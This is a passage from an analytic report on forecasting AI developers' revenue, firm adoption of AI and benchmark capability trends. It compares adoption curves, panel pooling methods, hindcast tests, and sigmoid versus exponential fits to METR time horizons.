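The right-hand side is the variance of growth rates across developers. It can't be negative, so the total's growth rate never falls if each developer grows at a constant rate. If the total's growth does slow, at least one developer's growth must have slowed, but we can't infer anything about individual developers from faster growth in the total.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's rising share of the total could explain this acceleration, because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. Todd asks whether Anthropic will keep growing at that pace once it makes up most of the total or slow to OpenAI's rate.

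Quarterly revenue since then is early evidence on this question. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars, using figures from Dina, Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*. OpenAI's first-quarter figure is calculated from its reported second-quarter growth.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total |
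|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| Second | 11.6 (+144%) | 6.7 (+18%) | 18.3 (+75%) |
| Third | 17.0 (+47%) | 10.0 (+49%) | 27.0 (+48%) |

Anthropic supplied 63% of the total in the second quarter, and in the third its growth fell to OpenAI's rate. Growth in the total slowed from an annualised 9.5-fold to 4.8-fold, even though OpenAI's growth more than doubled. Modelling each developer separately shows both changes, while the total alone would suggest a general slowdown.

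One quarter of fast growth isn't enough to answer Todd's question. Freedom Bunker, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's run rate was still about 50 billion dollars at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The run rate had therefore not grown in the two months after that quarter.

Run rates and quarterly totals also give different growth rates. Todd's annualised figure of 81-fold for Anthropic's growth in early 2026 means that its run rate tripled in three months. The filed accounts imply revenue of about 2.0 billion dollars in the last quarter of 2025, so quarterly revenue grew 2.3-fold, or 30-fold annualised. Run-rate growth compares the final months of two quarters, while a quarterly total averages three months and so reflects changes later. Mixing the two in one series would create false changes in the growth rate.

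### Curves for adoption

Tenfold growth can't last, because at that rate the second developer in the example would earn 100 trillion dollars in year 5, close to the world's entire annual output. The share of firms or people using a product can't exceed 100%, so forecasters of adoption usually fit an S-curve.

In the logistic curve, people adopt because others have. If $A$ is the share that has adopted, $M$ the ceiling and $q$ the strength of imitation, adoption grows at the rate

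$$\frac{dA}{dt}=qA\left(1-\frac{A}{M}\right).$$

In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass added people who adopt without waiting for others. With $F=A/M$ as the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, his model is

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=(p+qF)(1-F).$$

The coefficient $p$ measures the influence of advertising and other outside sources, and $1-F$ is the fraction still to adopt. A later survey of published applications found averages of about 0.03 for $p$ and 0.38 for $q$. With those values, new adoption peaks after $\ln(q/p)/(p+q)=6.2$ years, when 46% of eventual adopters have adopted.

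Early adoption data, like early benchmark scores, contain little information about the ceiling. The proportional growth rate in the logistic equation is $q(1-A/M)$, so the ceiling $M$ has little effect on growth while adoption $A$ is small. With $q=0.5$, ceilings of 50% and 100% give growth rates of 0.45 and 0.475 a year at 5% adoption, but 0.10 and 0.30 at 40% adoption.

### Eurostat's panel of countries

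Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten employees which AI technologies they use. The table shows the percentage of firms using at least one, for three countries near the top of the 2025 ranking and three at the bottom. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Gain in logits per year | Ceiling of exact logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
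| Denmark | 15.2 | 27.6 | 42.0 | 0.70 | 68% |
| Finland | 15.1 | 24.4 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 148% |
| Sweden | 10.4 | 25.1 | 35.0 | 0.77 | 39% |
| Bulgaria | 3.6 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 0.46 | 10% |
| Poland | 3.7 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 0.44 | 15% |
| Romania | 1.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 0.64 | 9% |

Adoption rose by 27 percentage points in Denmark in two years and by fewer than four in Romania, but the two countries moved at nearly the same pace on the logit scale. A multilevel model with a level and a logit slope for each country therefore describes these data well. Data from all 27 member states are enough to estimate how much the slopes vary. Fitting a level and slope to three dates leaves one spare observation per country for judging the scatter. Adding the 2021 round would help, but Denmark's 2021 figure of about 24% is well above its 2023 figure, which makes it doubtful that the rounds are comparable.

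The ceilings are another matter. A logistic curve has three parameters, so it passes exactly through three points. For equally spaced shares $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the ceiling satisfies

$$\frac{1}{M}=\frac{\frac{1}{p_1p_3}-\frac{1}{p_2^2}}{\frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_3}-\frac{2}{p_2}}.$$

The results range from 9% for Romania to an impossible 148% for Finland. Denmark's 68% looks reasonable, but it would have been 61% if the 2025 survey had found 41% instead of 42%, and 76% if it had found 43%.

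The choice of ceiling hardly matters for a forecast of next year. The curve with a ceiling of 68% puts Denmark at 54% in 2026, and a straight line in logits, which has a ceiling of 100%, puts it at 59%. But by 2028 the two forecasts are 65% and 85%.

Random effects for the ceilings would let countries with little information borrow from the others:

$$\operatorname{logit}(M_j)=m+u_j.$$

Suppose the average ceiling is 70%, the $u_j$ have a standard deviation of 0.7 logits, and Romania's own estimate of 9% has a standard error of 3 logits. Romania's estimate gets a weight of only 5%, so its pooled ceiling is 67%. The long-term forecast for Romania depends almost entirely on the average ceiling.

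No country in the table has clearly levelled off, so the average ceiling has to come from outside the table. Partial pooling can't supply it, because pooling only shares information that the countries' data already contain. An analyst could take the distribution of ceilings from an older technology such as cloud computing, which about 45% of EU firms bought in 2023. This would assume that AI eventually spreads to a similar share of firms, so the analyst should try several average ceilings.

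Countries also share shocks. In five of the six countries, the logit gain was smaller in 2025 than in 2024, and the average gain fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Two yearly changes are too few to tell whether growth was starting to slow or 2024 was unusually strong, when many firms first tried chatbots. Having 27 countries doesn't help much, because their data all cover the same two years.

### When the question changes

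The US Census Bureau surveys firms about AI every two weeks, which gives far more dates than Eurostat's annual survey. But in November 2025 it changed the question from whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services to whether it used AI in any business function. A builder that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could now answer yes. The reported share jumped from about 10% to about 17% in a few weeks, more than firms' actual use had grown.

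The jump from about 10% to 17% is 0.61 on the logit scale. Under the old question, the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later, or 0.53 logits a year, so the new wording added more than a year's worth of apparent growth. An analyst who joined the two series would estimate growth of 0.74 logits a year, which is 40% too fast. Starting from 17%, the share would reach 30% after another year at that rate, compared with 26% at the old rate.

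For industry $s$ at date $t$, a regression can estimate the effect of the change as a separate jump:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{st})=a_s+b_st+c_sD_t+e_{st},$$

where $D_t$ is 0 under the old question and 1 under the new one. The jump needs its own value in each industry. Software companies that already used AI in their products answered yes to both questions, while industries that use AI mainly in the office would show a larger jump. With many survey rounds on each side, the jumps and slopes are easy to estimate.

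However, the regression can't separate the effect of the new wording from a real change at the same time. It also assumes that both kinds of use grow at the same rate. If office use spreads faster than use in production, the slope changes when the question changes, and an analyst could mistake this for faster adoption. Asking the same firms both questions over several months would provide the conversion directly.

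### Rivals for one budget

Companies that build AI compete for the same chips, power and capital, while firms that adopt it don't noticeably reduce the supply for others. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by 5 billion dollars because suppliers delivered computing capacity late. According to Nolan, Anthropic returned to an operating loss mainly because it had to buy compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. Power is scarce enough that developers arrange their own. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cites an unconfirmed report that Anthropic committed 3.4 billion dollars to gas-fired generators.

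Capital may soon limit growth as well. In the first nine months of 2026, the four large companies generated 498 billion dollars of cash from operations and invested 496.7 billion. In the same months of 2025, they had 144 billion left over after investing. Investment grew by 93% between the two periods, while cash from operations grew by 24%. If both kept growing at those rates, the companies would need 341 billion from other sources over the same months of 2027. They have already begun to borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that these four and Oracle issued 218 billion dollars of bonds in nine months. A trend line fitted to past investment does not account for how much lenders will provide.

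The companies also finance and supply one another. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least 110 billion dollars with Amazon and about 114.5 billion with Google, both among its largest shareholders. If Anthropic's sales fall short of expectations, Amazon and Google could lose a customer and part of their investment at the same time. Forecast errors for the three companies would then be positively correlated.

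Competition for customers has the opposite effect. In OpenRouter data cited by the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's share of business spending relative to Anthropic's rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out. OpenRouter is a service that gives access to many developers' models. The share has since fallen to the mid-30s, and much of each company's gain came from the other.

The correlation between two developers' forecast errors affects the forecast of their combined revenue much more than the forecast for either one. Suppose the developers have equal revenue and each one's log forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviation for the total is about 0.15 if the errors have a correlation of −0.5, and 0.26 if the correlation is 0.5. Chip shortages raise the correlation, while customers switching between developers lowers it. Three quarterly revenue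 figures are far too few to estimate the net effect.

Forecasts made separately for each developer can also add up to more compute than will exist. Suppose three developers use 40%, 35% and 25% of the available compute, and their trends imply that their use will grow to 3, 2.5 and 2 times its current level over the next year. Together they would need 2.6 times today's supply. If supply only doubles, at least one forecast must be wrong. Scaling all three down by the same proportion gives 2.3, 1.9 and 1.6 times current use, but the richest developer may outbid the others.

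A forecaster can avoid this inconsistency by forecasting the total supply first and then how developers divide it. If $c_{jt}$ is developer $j$'s compute and developer 1 is the reference, the second step models

$$\ln\frac{c_{jt}}{c_{1t}}=a_j+b_jt+e_{jt}.$$

Converting these ratios back into shares guarantees that they sum to one, so the forecasts cannot assign the same compute to two developers. Total compute needs a separate forecast, based on chip production, power and finance.

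## How such forecasts do on data they have not seen

A model can fit past revenue or benchmark scores closely and still forecast badly, because every extra coefficient also helps it fit noise. To test its forecasts, the forecaster can wait for new data or run a *hindcast*, which uses only the data available at a past date to make a forecast and compares it with what happened next.

### Moving the forecast date forward

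A single hindcast may succeed by luck, so in a *rolling-origin* test the forecaster repeats it from many dates. The first forecast might use scores up to January 2025 to predict those 3, 6 and 12 months later. The forecaster then moves the origin to April, refits the model with the new data and forecasts again. Errors grow with the horizon, so each horizon needs its own average error. One-year forecasts made every quarter overlap, so two years of quarterly origins give eight such forecasts but only two that cover separate periods.

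Ordinary *cross-validation* instead hides a random tenth of the scores, predicts them from the rest, and repeats this until each score has been hidden once. With a time series, this means using later scores to predict earlier ones. Suppose a developer's quarterly scores follow a random walk with shocks of 2 points. The scores just before and after a hidden one are usually known, and their midpoint misses it by about 1.4 points. A real forecast four quarters ahead would miss by 4 points, even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

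To relate their capability scores to METR's time horizons, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and checked it on the other 40%. This is a reasonable test of whether the two scales agree. However, the random split used newer models to help predict older ones, so the $R^2$ of 0.85 doesn't measure how well the line would predict the next model's horizon.

Later information can leak into a hindcast even when the data are sorted by date. Epoch revises old scores, so a hindcast from mid-2025 should use the edition of the index available then. A hindcast from August 2024 also can't include a break in September 2024, because nobody knew yet that reasoning models were about to change the trend.

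A split by date tests forecasts for developers already in the panel. To test forecasts for a newcomer, the analyst has to remove one developer entirely, fit the model to the other developers' scores up to the forecast origin, forecast the missing developer's later releases, and repeat this for each developer. Keeping the other developers' later scores would leak the industry's shared progress. The analyst should also remove fine-tuned copies of the missing developer's models, because they reveal its level.

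### Three rivals and a small trial

A panel model should beat three simple forecasts: *no change*, which repeats the developer's last score, one pooled line for all developers, and a separate line for each. The table shows what each method would have forecast on 1 January 2026, with lines fitted to the ECI records from o1-mini onward.

| Target | Actual | No change | Own line | Pooled line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
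| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb 2026 | 155.9 | 154.7 | 156.3 | 156.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 Mar 2026 | 157.9 | 154.7 | 157.3 | 157.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 Apr 2026 | 161.3 | 154.7 | 159.1 | 159.0 |
| Google's best model by 13 Aug 2026 | 157.1 | 153.4 | 163.0 | 163.0 |

For OpenAI, the two lines miss by about 1 point on average, and the no-change forecast misses by 3.7. For Google, both lines miss by 5.9 points and the no-change forecast misses by 3.7. The two lines are almost identical because seven of the nine records are OpenAI's and Google's two records happen to have the same slope, so this trial can't show whether pooling helps.

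This test is also biased against the no-change forecast, which repeats the old record and is always too low because a new record is by definition higher. A proper test would include every main release, whether or not it set a record, and would use the scores available in January 2026. Most of the scores here come from the July edition.

### Scoring intervals

A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times out of ten, but a forecaster could achieve that with absurdly wide intervals. The *interval score*, which Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery discussed in 2007, penalises both width and misses. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $y$, it is

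$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0),$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.1 for a 90% interval and lower scores are better. Earlier, a straight line gave an interval of 167 to 172 for the best ECI score on 1 January 2027, and a random walk gave 165 to 179. If the best score is 170, the line gets 5 and the random walk 14. If it is 174, the figure Globaia reported for November, the line gets $5+20\times2=45$ and the random walk still gets 14.

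Checking coverage requires many forecasts. Intervals that contain the outcome only 70% of the time still have a 15% chance of containing at least nine of ten independent outcomes.

### When pooling helps

Economists have run these comparisons on much larger panels. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, start from the trade-off between two errors. Estimating every unit separately adds an average squared error of $h/T$, which shrinks as the number of periods $T$ grows. Pooling adds an error $\Delta$ that comes from ignoring the differences between units, and more data doesn't reduce it. If past shocks don't affect the predictors, the best weight on the separate forecasts is

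$$\omega=\frac{\Delta}{\Delta+h/T}.$$

Suppose $\Delta=2$ and $h=20$. With five periods, separate estimation adds 4 to the squared error, pooling adds 2 and the best combination adds 1.3. With twenty periods, separate estimation adds 1, pooling still adds 2 and the best combination adds 0.7. When units differ in only one coefficient, giving each unit its own weight in the formula produces the same weights as partial pooling.

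Pesaran and colleagues tested the methods on simulated panels of 100 units. The table gives each method's average squared error divided by that of separate estimates, so values below 1 are improvements. The predictors are one standard deviation from their averages. Empirical Bayes is a form of partial pooling.

| Method | 20 periods, same slopes | 20 periods, very different slopes | 100 periods, same slopes | 100 periods, very different slopes |
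|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.744 | 1.049 | 1.065 | 1.572 |
| Fixed effects, common slope | 0.752 | 1.388 | 0.972 | 1.540 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Combined pooled and separate | 0.806 | 0.855 | 0.985 | 0.995 |

Full pooling is best in short panels whose units share a slope, but it is less accurate when slopes differ. In all of these cases, partial pooling and combinations come close to the best method and do at least as well as separate estimates.

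The methods differ less when the predictors are close to their averages. In a trend forecast, the predictor is the date, which is never close to its average because future dates lie outside the sample. For five evenly spaced releases over two years, a date one year after the last release is 2.8 standard deviations from the average date. Both the benefit of pooling similar developers and the harm from pooling different ones should therefore be larger for trend forecasts.

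In real data, the gains were modest on average but consistent. Pesaran and colleagues forecast quarterly house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas, refitting each model on the latest 60 quarters and making 128 forecasts per area. Compared with separate estimates for each area, pooling reduced the average squared error by 8% and was more accurate in 61% of areas. Empirical Bayes reduced the error by 10% and was more accurate in 94% of areas. The separate estimates were the least accurate of the eight methods in 57% of areas.

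Their second application forecast monthly inflation in 187 categories of US consumer prices. Pooling cut the average squared error by 12%, and empirical Bayes cut it by 11%. But pooling beat separate estimates in only 44% of categories, while empirical Bayes did so in 98%. Pooling's average gain probably comes from large improvements in a few volatile categories. A forecaster who cares about every developer should therefore report how often a method beats separate estimates as well as its average error.

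Badi Baltagi's review articles of 2008 and 2013, as Pesaran and colleagues summarise them, examine a related forecast that uses a unit's past errors. The simplest version adds a fraction of the unit's average past deviation to the common forecast. If levels and errors both have a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer whose last four releases averaged 3 points above the common line gets a forecast 2.4 points above it.

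These results support partial pooling for AI, but they come from much better conditions. Pesaran and colleagues had hundreds of units and 60 periods in every estimation window. Their theory assumes that the predictors' averages don't change over time and that units are at most weakly related, and neither is true of AI developers. They also found that a fully Bayesian version was highly sensitive to the choice of priors, which is a particular concern with only five developers.

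### Six laws and 62 technologies

Researchers can also use hindcasts to compare the shapes of curves. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on the costs of 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of annual data each. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law it falls with cumulative production, and under Goddard's with annual production. The other three were a lagged version of Wright's law and two laws with more than one predictor. Nagy and colleagues fitted each law to the data before each possible forecast origin and forecast costs for all the later years.

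Nordhaus's law, which combines time with cumulative production, fitted the past well but produced such large and erratic forecast errors that the final comparison excluded it. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. AI forecasters have the same problem separating the effect of compute from that of time. The forecasts from Wright's law also used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

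Nagy and colleagues described how forecast errors grow with a multilevel model that gave each technology its own initial error and growth rate. The square root of the logarithmic error grew at a typical rate of 2.5% a year. Using data ending in 2009, they expected forecasts of the cost of solar electricity to be off by about a factor of two for 2020 and a factor of five for 2030.

The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws. Someone forecasting AI may therefore learn more about likely errors from how erratic a series has been than from choosing between similar curves. But none of the six laws has a ceiling, so the study can't show whether AI progress will level off.

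### Backtests of AI benchmark scores

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six ways to forecast the best score on a benchmark. Two predict the score directly from training compute or release date, using an S-curve. The other four first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line and then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. That measure is either a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, or a weighted average of its scores on other benchmarks.

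The test used 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The models were sorted by date and divided into four groups. Each method was fitted to the first group and tested on the second, then fitted to the first two and tested on the third, and finally fitted to the first three and tested on the fourth. The table gives each method's typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

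| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Average of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute in forecasts that used an intermediate measure, which is convenient because compute figures are often missing. But this ranking is tentative because the test included few record-setting models and some test periods lasted only two months.

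All six methods fit a common curve to all developers, and the comparison doesn't include a forecast of no change, which would be hard to beat over two months. For example, if a score rises from 50% to 80% in a year along an S-curve, the old score is only 6 points too low after two months, while the best method's error is 8.2 points.

Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts for three AI agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests software repairs, Cybench tests hacking skills and RE-Bench tests machine-learning research. The researchers based their forecasts on release date and Chatbot Arena ratings, and made separate forecasts for a simple setup and for the best published setups.

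| Benchmark | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setup | Expected date of high score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | Oct 2025 to Sep 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | Apr 2026 to Apr 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.0 in December 2026 | Aug 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates are for the best setup, except on RE-Bench, where a score of 1.0 equals the human experts' baseline.

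Anthropic announced a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The best-setup forecast was about 6 points too high, a smaller error than in the backtest. The simple-setup forecast was much too low, since the same model scored about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard with little more than a command line. On Cybench, Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, which already exceeds the best-setup forecast of 66%, although the model had ten attempts at each task. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too conservative.

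Flaws in SWE-bench Verified make its result harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, have tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed all of these could score at most 84%, below the forecast of 87%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. The RE-Bench forecast has an interval of almost eight years, so wide that nearly any outcome would fall inside it.

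Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the best capability scores up to the start of September 2024 and held back the later data. The line slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They chose that date as a hard case because it fell just before the first reasoning model, and every later model to set a record was a reasoning model. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one cutoff date and one pooled line, so it gives little evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

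They also tested how soon a forecaster could notice a change of pace. In simulated data with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. But when the pace had not changed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so a forecaster who switched to a faster trend at every alarm would often be wrong.

### A sigmoid or an exponential

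In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenged METR's claim that time horizons grow exponentially. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to METR's 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, when growth in minutes per year is fastest, was 6 June 2025. METR had placed the inflection of such a curve far in the future.

The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison isn't fair because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 20% error on a two-hour horizon counts 576 times as much as a 20% error on a five-minute one, so the newest models largely determine the fit. One of Ge and colleagues' own exponential models has an error of 2,875, even though it includes METR's curve as a special case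 and so could have matched its error of 340. They acknowledge that the loss functions differ and that they measured every error on the data used for fitting.

Even with the same loss function, early data can't reliably separate the two curves. Let $E$ be an exponential that matches a sigmoid's early growth, and let $L$ be the sigmoid's ceiling. The sigmoid's horizon $h$ is then

$$h=E\left(1-\frac{h}{L}\right).$$

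When the sigmoid reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential. METR's uncertainty for a single model can be a factor of two, which easily hides that gap. If the horizon initially doubles every seven months, the exponential is 2.2 times as high as the sigmoid two years after that point and 4.9 times as high after three.

Later horizons are strong evidence against the sigmoid with an inflection in June 2025. This curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, so that halfway point should lie between METR's estimates for o3 (April 2025, about 110 minutes) and GPT-5 (August, 137 minutes), which puts the ceiling at roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, reached 320 minutes on METR's new task suite and about 290 on the old one. Its interval included values below four hours, but the interval around Claude Opus 4.6's 12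 hours did not. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that these results refute less directly. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning, with inflections in November 2024 and June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. But METR's trend, which doubles every seven months, was too slow. Starting from about 162 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the last model in the data, it would reach only 5.6 hours by July. Opus 4.6 had passed that five months earlier, even if the new suite inflated its measured horizon by 55%, as it did GPT-5's.

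Growth could still depend on new breakthroughs, as it does in the two-part model. Ge and colleagues present that model as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. To test it, a forecaster would have to fix the ceiling and the dates in advance, because adding another sigmoid after each breakthrough could fit any past growth. The test would also need harder tasks than those in METR's current suite.

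Computer chips show how long such a dispute can last. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* reports that S-curves are also compatible with the data behind Moore's law, and that the doubling time for components per chip lengthened from one year to two. Growth continued at the slower rate, so forecasters couldn't have located the ceiling from the slowdown alone.

Rolling forecasts are a better basis for choosing a curve than fit to past data. Epoch used rolling forecasts to compare eight curves for the frontier trend, but did not compare ways of pooling data across developers.

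### A fair test for a panel model

None of the multilevel or panel studies of AI capability described earlier seems to have compared its forecasts for later dates with all three simple rivals. Sloth, the model by Maia Polo and colleagues, comes closest, but its test was across model sizes, not dates.

A suitable test would include every main release from each developer, scored in the editions available at the time. For each quarterly forecast date since mid-2024, the analyst would fit a multilevel model and the three rival methods, then forecast 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The analyst would also add a forecast that starts at each developer's last score and rises at the pooled slope. Comparing it with the multilevel model would show whether the developer-specific slopes improve the forecasts or whether any gain comes only from starting at the right level. A second round would leave out each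 developer in turn and treat it as a newcomer. A no-change forecast for a newcomer needs at least one release, and a separate line needs at least two.

An analyst can compare two forecasting methods by averaging the difference in their squared errors across developers at each date, then testing whether the mean of these averages over all dates differs from zero. Averaging across developers first keeps a shock that hits all of them at once from counting as many separate results. Pesaran and colleagues use a test of this kind.

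Even so, a small advantage would be hard to establish. If the multilevel model were more accurate than another method in 60% of comparisons, the analyst would need about 190 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty developers and eight quarterly forecast origins give 160 comparisons at each horizon. If results correlate at 0.5 between developers, those 160 provide only as much information as about 15 independent comparisons, and overlapping forecasts reduce the number further. Publishing dated forecasts from all the methods now would at least keep later data from influencing them, and each new release would add to the evidence.
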